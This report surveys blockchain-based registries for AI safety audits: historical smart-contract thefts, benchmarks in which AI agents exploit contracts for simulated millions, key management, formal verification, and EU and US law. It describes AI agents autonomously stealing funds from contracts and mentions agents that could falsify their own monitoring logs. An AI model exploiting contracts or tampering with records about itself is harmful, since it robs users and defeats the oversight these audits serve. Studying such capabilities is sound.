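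The announcement doesn't require a distributed ledger or name any users. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's arm for blockchain and related technology, hosts the standard as a "community lab", a place for early projects. The Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026) reports that the Society had joined as an associate member in April. Hosting gives the standard a neutral home but isn't evidence that the standard works.

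Several of the Society's leading figures come from the cryptocurrency world. Its chair, Sheila Warren, was the founding chief executive of the Crypto Council for Innovation and still advises it, according to Constellation Research's *Sheila Warren*. Chris Giancarlo, a former US financial regulator nicknamed "Crypto Dad", is also involved.

### The dispute over blockchains

Wang argues for decentralised checking in Roberts (2026), *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*. She thinks people can't review each action once agents carry out trillions of transactions, so machines must monitor machines. She describes two current choices for who runs the monitoring: "trust me, bro", where AI companies watch their own agents, and "trust *those* bros", where an outside group such as METR does it. She would instead make agents prove that they have permission to act, and would keep their logs where the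 agents can't falsify them, partly by using distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs.

She also says that "AI people hate crypto people" and think anyone who mentions blockchain is "a total loser". This is one person's impression, but Roberts finds the hostility understandable after years of cryptocurrency scams. The hostility is a practical reason to prefer a transparency log, since an audit record does little good if AI developers refuse to use it.

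In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, Schneier (2019) makes the best-known case against blockchains. He argues that a blockchain shifts trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software, computers and networks, and that users often have no remedy when one of these fails. He adds that people remain in charge, because they can agree to change a blockchain's rules, and most users reach it through a few companies. He dismisses private blockchains as append-only records with a list of approved writers. Amer, a computer engineer at Santa Clara University, disputed this view in a reply.

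Schneier's complaint about the energy used in mining no longer applies to Ethereum, which gave up mining in 2022. His warnings about losing all one's money apply much more to bonds and deposits than to a registry of hashes. But another of his remarks fits the audit disputes of 2026 very well: "Manipulating audit data is probably not your major security risk." This makes transparency logs less urgent, as well as blockchains, because a log is a cheaper way to deal with the same limited problem.

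Roberts reported in October that Schneier sits on the advisory board of Wang's organisation, the Advanced AI Society. This doesn't mean he has changed his mind about blockchains, because Proof-of-Control's stated aim is tamper-evident evidence, which a witnessed log could also store.

Wang is right that a single monitor is a weak point, but spreading a record over thousands of computers decentralises only its storage. None of those computers monitors the agent directly. They store what an enclave, monitoring software or the operator reports, so anything omitted from the report is missing from every copy. A ledger also cannot replace work like METR's at Anthropic, which uncovered flaws that nobody had known to record.

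## When the contract itself fails: The DAO, Beanstalk, Euler and AI-found exploits

Many designs for AI audits put auditors' deposits, developers' bonds or the list of accepted auditors in a smart contract. Anyone who finds a bug in the contract's code can often take money at once, with no bank or court to stop them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 attacks on smart contracts from 2020 to 2026. The attackers made about $1.1 billion in total, with a median of $49,000 per attack. The best-known cases show the risks a registry of AI audits would face.

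### The theft that Ethereum reversed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016 about 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, worth around $150 million and equal to 14% of all ether, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. Members could vote on investments or leave with their share.

When a member left, the contract sent the money before updating its record of what it owed. On 17 June a thief exploited this mistake to collect the same share many times in a single transaction, as Buterin's *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) explained that day. The thief took 3.6 million ether, 28% of the fund. WithSecure (2016) valued this at $53 million and bad.technology at about $60 million. The estimates probably differ because the price of ether was falling. According to WithSecure, five days before the theft one of The DAO's creators had written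 about the same kind of mistake in similar software and said The DAO was not at risk.

The investors got their money back largely because The DAO's own rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first planned a software update that would freeze the ether, but *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) warned that a flaw in the update would let attackers slow the network without paying fees. The developers then offered a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's rules that older software rejects. A public vote decided whether Geth, a leading Ethereum program, would adopt the fork by default (Ethereum Foundation, *To fork or not to fork*, 2016). In July the fork moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. People who objected kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

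The blocks that contain the theft are still part of Ethereum's history, although people often say that the fork rewrote it. The fork changed who held the money from a later block onwards. If an auditor had anchored a report in May 2016, its hash would still be on both blockchains with its original date. The deposits and certificates in a contract's current state are less secure, because they can change if enough of the network accepts new software.

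A split also creates two copies of every registry. An auditor who later withdraws a certificate has to do so on both blockchains, or some readers will still see it as valid. The auditor's deposit exists twice too, in coins with very different prices.

In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd complained that Ethereum's developers, including Buterin, were pressing for a fork even though the faulty program was not part of Ethereum itself. Ethereum has not made a similar fork since, even after a fault in a popular wallet permanently froze about 514,000 ether in 2017. An auditor whose deposit is stolen should therefore not expect a fork to recover it.

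### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency that was meant to be worth one dollar, and people who deposited money could vote on changes to its contracts. In April 2022 somebody proposed a change that would transfer the project's assets to the proposer. Under an emergency rule, a large enough majority could put any proposal into effect after 24 hours.

When the 24 hours were up, the attacker took out a *flash loan*, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If they don't, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan, so lenders can offer huge sums without collateral. The attacker borrowed at least $350 million, deposited it to get votes, approved the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

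The security company PeckShield estimated that Beanstalk lost $182 million (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). The attacker kept much less. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the profit at $76 million, while CoinDesk (2022) quotes PeckShield's figure of at least $80 million. By then, Beanstalk's currency had fallen 86% below its intended price.

Suppose token holders vote on the rules of an AI audit registry in the same way. An attacker who borrowed a majority of the tokens could add a made-up auditor to the accepted list, mark withdrawn certificates as current and take every auditor's deposit. The other token holders could restore the list the next day, but they couldn't recover the deposits, and an insurer's smart contract might already have acted on a false certificate.

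A registry can block votes made with flash-loaned tokens by counting only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared. A week's delay between a vote and its effect also helps, since it gives members time to read the change, object or withdraw their deposits. An attacker could still use an ordinary loan. At 10% a year, borrowing $350 million for a week would cost about $670,000 in interest, but the lender would normally want collateral worth more than the loan.

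A delay before a proposal takes effect helps only if someone reviews the proposal in that time. Beanstalk's malicious proposal was public for a day, and nobody stopped it. Delays also slow urgent repairs, which is why projects have emergency rules. A registry could let a named guardian suspend an auditor or a payment immediately, but require a vote and a week's wait to add an auditor or release money. A dishonest guardian could then disrupt the registry but not steal anything.

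### What several audits were worth at Euler

Euler, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $197 million in March 2023, although several security companies had reviewed its contracts. The mistake was in a function that Euler's developers had added in 2022. It let users give away part of the deposit securing their loans but did not check that the rest still covered what they owed.

Most of the reviews came before this function existed. A registry that compared the hash of the reviewed code with the hash of the code in use would have shown that those reviews were out of date. But the company Sherlock had reviewed the new function and missed the problem, so its entry would have passed every check.

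Sherlock also insured Euler, so this is a rare real case of an auditor with money at risk. It approved a claim of about $4.5 million, or 2.3% of the loss. The thief later returned nearly all the stolen money, though nothing in the contract required it.

A long record without accidents doesn't guarantee safety either. In November 2025, thieves took more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer, which had operated for years and been audited multiple times, according to Brave New Coin's *AI agents can now steal millions from crypto contracts, new research shows*.

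A recorded audit is therefore fairly weak evidence that a contract is safe, and probably even weaker evidence that an AI model is. When thieves empty a contract, everybody can see that its auditors missed something, but a dangerous ability that auditors miss in an AI model may not come to light for years.

### AI agents that find faults for a dollar

Until recently, a small or obscure contract had some protection because few people had the skill and patience to study it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how far AI agents had changed this in a study Anthropic published in December 2025. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets up to an hour to find the fault and take money from the contract in a simulated copy of the blockchain. With up to eight attempts each, ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts and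 took a simulated $550.1 million.

The models might have read about many of these attacks during training, so the fairer test used 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of that sum, so the dollar total is much less informative than the success rate.

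Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Both agents found two new faults, worth $3,694 in the simulation. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each on average, so its profit was only $109 per fault. Four days after the agents found one of the faults, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

Those contracts held little money, and a contract full of auditors' deposits would be a far better target. At $1.22 per attempt, attacking a contract that holds $10 million breaks even on average if one attempt in eight million succeeds. In the December study, the amount agents could steal depended mainly on how much a contract held, not on its complexity. A registry that stores only hashes and signatures gives thieves very little to take, but adding stakes and bonds makes it worth attacking.

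In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting contracts, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, released just over six months earlier. The benchmark draws on 117 faults from 40 audits. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the faults rated severe could not be exploited in practice, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, and the next-best model tested took about $20 million.

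CyberChainBench, from June, compares how well AI agents attack and repair smart contracts. For the attacks, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, was told which function was faulty. It earned on average 43.7% of what the real attackers had taken, at a cost of $2.39 per case. It produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases. Repair is harder partly because it must block the attack without breaking anything honest users rely on.

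It is less clear how often real thieves use AI. A security engineer at Hacken told DL News that attackers were probing thousands of contracts within minutes, in patterns consistent with AI. Nobody has confirmed that AI was used in the $26 million theft from Truebit, although two of the models Cheng and colleagues tested could reproduce it in simulation.

Hiding a contract's source code does not reliably protect it. Thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts whose source was hidden, according to a Chainalysis analysis in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. Published source code does help AI attackers, as *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) notes, but an audit registry needs it so that people can check the registry's rules. Its designers would do better to run the same AI agents on the code before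 launch. A thousand attempts at $2.39 each would cost $2,390. If they all failed, that would be encouraging, but a later model might still find a flaw.

### Who should be able to change the contract

If an agent finds a fault after the registry has opened and nobody can change the contract, the fault stays. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let their code be replaced. The owners of the other 388 could at best warn users or move to a new contract. Moving a registry would be awkward, because every insurer's contract that reads the old address would need to change too.

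The usual alternative is a forwarding contract, which lets the holder of an *upgrade key* replace the code behind it. The key holder can repair a fault within minutes, but can also install code that hands them all the deposits or accepts certificates from an auditor they invented. People who chose a blockchain to avoid trusting an administrator must then trust the key holder. There is still a strong case for having some way to intervene when a contract fails. Soon after the attack on The DAO, one of the essays listed in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) argued that smart contracts need "escape hatches".

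Splitting the power among several keys helps, but it involves a trade-off between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. In the table, each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost.

| Signatures needed to change the contract | Chance that thieves can change it | Chance that its owners can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
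| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring signatures from three of five key holders is less secure than it looks, because the keys are seldom independent. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without taking its staff's keys. They altered the web page on which the staff approved transactions, so that a change to the wallet contract's code looked like a routine transfer. For an audit registry, the five key holders should work for different organisations and use different software to check what they are signing. If they all work for AI developers, the developers control the registry.

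It would also help to limit what an upgrade can change. A small contract that nobody can change could hold the deposits and old entries, while a second, replaceable contract holds the list of accepted auditors. A corrupt group of key holders could then admit a fake auditor, but could not take deposits or alter past entries. The slashing rules would also have to be permanent, since anyone who can rewrite them can take the deposits. Nobody could fix a mistake in the permanent contract, which is a good reason to keep it very short.

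### Lost keys, stolen keys and withdrawn certificates

An auditor that loses its only key can't sign new reports, withdraw an old certificate or recover its deposit, and a thief who has the key can do all three.

A registry can reduce the damage by giving each auditor a *recovery key*, which the auditor keeps offline and uses only to cancel or replace their everyday signing key. Suppose a thief copies an auditor's everyday key on 10 May and issues a false certificate for an AI model on 12 May. The auditor notices on 14 May and uses the recovery key to cancel the everyday key as of 10 May. The registry should reject everything signed with that key after 10 May but keep the auditor's certificate from 1 March. This works because the thief can't insert an entry into an older block. An ERC-7512 summary that exists only off-chain lacks this protection, because the thief can write any signing date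 on it.

Cancelling the key doesn't undo what other contracts did in the meantime. If an insurer's contract activated a policy on 12 May, the policy may still be in force. The insurer could avoid this by waiting a week before acting on any new certificate, which seems a short delay when an audit takes weeks or months.

A certificate may also need to be revoked because the audit was wrong or the model has changed. The original entry stays on the blockchain, so every contract or person relying on the certificate has to check its current status each time. The signature on a saved copy remains valid even after the certificate is revoked.

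Someone also has to decide to withdraw a certificate. An auditor may hesitate to embarrass a client or admit a mistake, so it could make sense to let a regulator or the registry's guardian suspend certificates too. That creates another key to steal, and a thief could use it to suspend a competitor's certificate just before a launch.

An expiry date is a simple way to limit how long a certificate stays valid if nobody can withdraw it. If certificates last six months and auditors issue them steadily, those in force when withdrawal fails will have three months left on average.

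### What a mathematical proof can rule out

Supporters of smart contracts can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program follows certain rules for every possible input, instead of testing some inputs and hoping the program handles the rest similarly. This used to be too expensive for most projects. Proving the operating system core seL4 correct took years of expert work, though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

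AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. They show that the programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a similar proof covering a complete program for the x86 processors that most servers use. Proofs about compiled code hold even if the compiler, which translates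 source code for the machine, has a bug.

Smart contracts suit this method because they are short and run in a precisely defined environment. In 2020 the company Runtime Verification proved that the compiled contract that takes deposits from people who help run Ethereum was correct. Nobody can change that contract, and it has since received tens of millions of ether without a theft. The permanent part of an audit registry could be about as small. Its designers could prove, for example, that only an auditor's own keys can change that auditor's entries, that the contract always holds enough money to repay every deposit, and that no rule change takes effect in less than a week.

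A proof shows only that a contract follows the rules people chose to prove. For The DAO, a suitable rule would have been that no member can withdraw more than their share, and trying to prove it should have exposed the mistake. For Euler, the rule would have been that users can't leave their own loans without enough collateral. Beanstalk is a harder case because its contract was supposed to carry out any proposal with a sufficient majority, and it did. An engineer could have proved that the contract followed this rule, and the theft would still have happened unless somebody had thought to require that voters own their tokens for more than an instant.

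Runtime Verification sells formal verification, but *The proof is in the spec*, which Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote for the company, is frank about the method's limits and warns that AI can get the rules wrong without anyone noticing. In one example, a tool translated the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45) into formal language and assumed that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement never applies, and a proof checker accepts it. Similarly, "no auditor loses a deposit without a finding of fault" is easy to prove for a registry that mistakenly accepts no auditors.

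They also point out that a proof may concern a simplified model of the program instead of the program itself. In one set of tests, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code. Working from the compiled code, as Anthropic and Leip did, largely avoids this problem. People must still read and agree on the rules, but they don't need to read the proofs, which can be enormous. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs in Anthropic's project at a billion lines.

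Even a perfect proof of the registry's code would not cover a stolen key, a false report from an oracle or a careless audit. It would also apply to only one version of the code, so the holders of an upgrade key would need a new proof for each change. The registry could require that proof automatically, as in Omohundro's provable contracts. The key holders could then repair faults without gaining the power to take deposits, if the original rules were correct.

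## What the law accepts as a record, an auditor and an assessment

A court or regulator may not treat a registry's entries as valid audits, even if the registry's code is flawless. The European Union has unusually detailed law on this. Its eIDAS regulation covers electronic records, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act covers the assessment of AI systems.

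### What a court presumes about a ledger

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services. A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers, which it divides into ordinary and *qualified* ledgers.

According to Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers*, a court may not reject a ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or is not a qualified ledger. An auditor can therefore already use an Ethereum entry as evidence, but may need an expert to explain why it is reliable. With a qualified ledger, the court presumes that the records are in the right order and that nobody has altered them, so anyone who disputes this must prove otherwise.

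The presumption covers only what is in the ledger. If an auditor recorded a hash, somebody still has to produce a report that matches it, and the court doesn't presume that the report is true. The article mentions the order of the records but not their dates. An older eIDAS service, the qualified timestamp, covers dates, and courts presume it to be accurate. An auditor who mainly wants to prove that a report existed by 1 March could buy a qualified timestamp and wouldn't need a ledger.

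### Whether a public blockchain could qualify

Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* gives four conditions. A qualified ledger must:

- be created and managed by one or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies that a national authority has approved and supervises;
- establish where each record came from;
- put the records in a unique chronological order;
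- make any later change immediately detectable.

Ethereum does well on the last two but fails the first, because no approved company created or manages it. A provider could argue that its "ledger" is only a registry contract it runs on Ethereum. The technical rules make that argument difficult, though they don't clearly rule it out. In the European Commission's *eIDAS - Qualified electronic ledgers* (2025), a distributed ledger includes the whole network of computers that store it, and the provider has to describe that network completely. The provider must also tell its supervisor a month before any planned change that could significantly affect the service. Ethereum's computers belong to thousands of strangers, and its developers don't need the provider's permission to change the software.

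A permissioned blockchain run by several approved companies would fit the rules much better. A transparency log would too, because the European standards body CEN (2026) has published a specification that covers both centralised and distributed ledgers.

The most useful requirement for AI audits may be that users of a qualified ledger must sign or seal their records with a certificate from an approved company that has checked who they are. Readers could then match a key to an auditor more reliably than by checking the auditor's website, and an impostor would find it much harder to register under a well-known name. An auditor could also attach such a signature to an Ethereum entry, even if Ethereum is not a qualified ledger.

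### People's names in a permanent record

The GDPR gives people the right to have incorrect data about them corrected and, in many cases, to have their data erased. It doesn't cover most of an audit entry, because a model's hash or a company's name isn't information about a person. But ERC-7512 has a field for the people who did the audit, and a registry like SIGIL's would record the reputation and lost deposits of auditors who may be individuals. An account address is also personal data if someone can reasonably link it to the person who owns it.

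The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July 2026, after publishing a draft in April 2025. The guidelines do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. They advise against putting personal data on a blockchain and recommend permissioned blockchains over public ones. They also advise organisations that don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes to consider another tool.

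Some respondents to the draft guidelines claimed that they would "ban Bitcoin", and others wanted an exemption for decentralised networks. The EDPB (2026) refused the exemption and kept its preference for permissioned blockchains, which make it easier to establish who is responsible for what. The guidelines suggest that the operators of a public blockchain's computers may themselves be responsible if they have a decisive influence over how the network handles personal data. The EDPB encourages such operators to form a legal entity, which seems unrealistic for Ethereum.

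The guidelines allow an organisation to put readable personal data on a public blockchain if its purpose justifies keeping the data public for as long as the blockchain exists and it has assessed and dealt with the risks. A public register of accredited auditing companies might meet this test, but publishing the name of every junior employee who worked on an audit seems harder to justify.

### When a hash is still personal data

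The usual answer is to keep personal data off-chain and record only a hash. In its summary of the 2025 draft, the EDPB (2025) calls this a good approach and says the hash can't identify anyone once the off-chain data is gone. But under the full guidelines, a hash of personal data is still personal data, even if its maker added a secret random number, or *salt*, before hashing. The hash should stop being linkable to a person only after its maker deletes the salt, provided nobody has leaked the salt or broken the hash function.

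Without a salt, outsiders can guess a name from its hash as easily as a result of "pass" or "fail". Few people evaluate frontier models full time, so anyone with a list of them could hash every name and identify the lead auditor in less than a second.

The salt creates a different problem for audits. If the auditor anchors a whole report with one salt and later deletes the salt to protect an employee, nobody can check the report any more. The EDPB acknowledges that making on-chain data anonymous will probably make it useless for its original purpose. An auditor can avoid most of this by splitting the file:

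1. It puts the findings in one file and the names of staff and interviewees in another.
2. It adds a different salt to each file and anchors the two hashes.
3. It publishes the findings with their salt, and keeps the names and their salt private.
4. If someone has a valid request for erasure, it deletes the second file and its salt. Readers can still check the findings.

The auditor must also keep identifying details out of the findings, since a phrase like "the head of security told us" may be as revealing as a name. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when an organisation needs the data for a legal claim, so the auditor may be able to keep the names for some years.

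The law firm Hunton reports that the EDPB also adopted draft guidelines in July 2026 on when data counts as anonymous. Until the guidelines are final, an auditor would be wise to treat every hash of personal data as personal data.

### How the AI Act has systems assessed

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave, but they don't need a certificate before release. A developer could therefore show the regulator a frontier safety audit on a blockchain as evidence, but the audit would have no special status under the Act.

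High-risk systems need a formal check, called a *conformity assessment*, before a company can sell them in the EU. Companies do many of these assessments themselves. Others require a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market | 2 December 2027 |
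| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | Whoever must assess the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. The leasing association Leaseurope gives the new dates.

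A system that meets the EU's *harmonised standards* is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that those standards cover. The standards were still incomplete when Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify a program that recognises emotions for an interactive film. They used a criteria catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of its six areas, reliability and fairness. The process exposed missing demographic data and led to a better model, but they concluded that passing did not amount to legal compliance. Recording the result on a blockchain would not have made the system compliant either.

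After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies and takes legal responsibility for it. The provider then registers most systems on the Act's list in an EU database run by the Commission. Much of the database is public, although entries about policing and migration are not. For registered systems, a blockchain registry would duplicate the official one and could not replace it.

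An assessment could also go out of date at different times under the law and under a smart contract. The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, but any modification changes the hash. If a provider fixes a trivial bug in April, the official assessment may still be valid while an insurer's smart contract detects a different hash and cancels the policy. Comparing hashes can't show whether a change is substantial, so somebody has to judge that.

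### A proposal to let delegates and contracts decide

*A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust* (Kulothungan, 2025) proposes a global system that would start with AI in finance. Banks, regulators and developers elect delegates, usually with votes weighted by the tokens they hold, and the delegates decide which AI systems are high-risk. Smart contracts then assess those systems "without manual oversight". The paper presents the proposed system as aligned with the AI Act.

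Under the Act, however, legislators decide what is high-risk, and the Commission can amend the list within limits. A vote by delegates would have no legal effect, and its result could differ from the Act's list. For example, the paper treats credit scoring, trading algorithms and fraud detection as high-risk, but of these the Act lists only credit scoring, and it explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that category.

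The automatic assessments are a more basic problem. A contract can check that a company has filed its documents and that a test score is above a limit, but not whether the company has thought properly about the risks or chosen suitable tests. Kulothungan also wants language software to translate laws into code, which carries the same risk of mistranslation as Omohundro's provable contracts. A provider could use such a contract to help with its assessment, but it would still have to sign the declaration and answer for any errors.

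Other parts of the paper's design do include people. Accredited auditors check high-risk systems and record the results on a permissioned blockchain that regulators can read, and a panel of experts settles disputes. This is the most promising part of the design, and a notified body could use something similar to share its certificates. But auditors can also earn tokens according to how well AI systems comply, which would give them a financial reason to find that a system complies. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess.

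To address privacy, Kulothungan proposes keeping personal data on a file-sharing network such as IPFS. That takes the data off the blockchain but doesn't guarantee it can be erased, because other computers on the network may keep copies. The paper reports no trial. Its timetable has pilots in more sectors and countries from 2026 and full use across the G20 countries by 2030.

### Voluntary auditors in the United States

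The United States has no equivalent of the conformity assessment for frontier AI. Technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 in which they agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is narrower than assessing whether a system is safe, because a system that works as intended can still help a criminal.

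Under deadlines set on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

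A public log could show whether a company met the first deadline, if the company and its auditor both signed an entry before the end of December. It would be much less useful for the January deadline, because a company could record almost any document as its "minimum standards". Missing a deadline would not itself break the law, but a company that falsely told customers or investors it had met one could face action under existing laws against deception. A signed entry would be good evidence in such a case.

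American courts can already accept blockchain records as evidence. Vermont has gone furthest. Under its 2016 law, courts presume that a properly verified blockchain record is authentic and that its date is correct. As in the EU, the presumption doesn't cover whether the record's contents are true.

### Who pays when the auditors are wrong

An auditor's contract with its client normally limits what the client can claim from the auditor. Customers and insurers who relied on the report have no contract with the auditor, and courts differ on whether they can sue. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's financial auditors owed no duty to investors who had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. An auditor who writes a certificate for other people's smart contracts to read might find that defence harder to use, because the certificate is meant for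 others to rely on.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland faced these claims after assessing the quality system of a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's top civil court dismissed a patient's claim that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the scandal broke. Despite the delay and inconsistent rulings, the patients had an identifiable company to sue. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have legal personality and, unless the state takes on the liability, suitable insurance, both of which an anonymous panel of token holders would lack.

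Collective auditors may also have more liability than they expect. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed a negligence suit to proceed against holders of voting tokens in bZx DAO, a lending project that had lost about $55 million to a thief. He accepted that the DAO could plausibly be a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts.

Suppose five auditors each deposit $10,000 and approve a model, and an insurer that relied on them loses $2 million. Slashing all five deposits would raise $50,000, or 2.5% of the loss. If a court treated the five as partners and the insurer could identify only the one who signed with her real name, she might owe the remaining $1.95 million, even if the anonymous auditors were the careless ones. Reputable auditors would therefore probably want to work through an insured company. Wyoming, for example, has let DAOs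 register as limited liability companies since 2021.

An audit doesn't remove the developer's liability. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for the harm their products cause. An auditor's approval is not a general defence.

### Who can correct an entry

No court can directly change an old Ethereum block, but courts and regulators can give orders to anyone they can identify. The practical effect of an order depends on what that person controls.

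| Mistake | Who can act | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| An entry contains wrong information about a named auditor | A data protection authority or a court | The auditing firm or registry adds a correction, or deletes the off-chain data and salt; the old entry stays |
| A notified body's certificate is no longer justified | The notified body, under the supervision of national authorities | The certificate loses its legal effect at once, but a blockchain copy is out of date until someone updates it |
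| A contract wrongly takes an individual auditor's deposit | The organisation responsible for the registry, or a court | The auditor gets a new payment; the original penalty stays visible |
| An anonymous auditor issued a false certificate | A court, in principle | Nothing, unless somebody else has the power to withdraw it |

The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one. If the law requires erasure, though, adding a correction is not enough, and the responsible organisation must make the old data anonymous. A registry that wrote "Anna Berg approved a malicious skill" directly on a public blockchain may be unable to do this.

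The GDPR may also restrict automatic penalties. It limits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and the EDPB says that a smart contract can make such decisions. An individual who lost a large deposit could therefore have the right to ask a human to review the decision, even after the contract had paid the money to someone else. A registry with European auditors would need a person with the authority to overrule the contract, and enough money held outside the contract to pay a refund.
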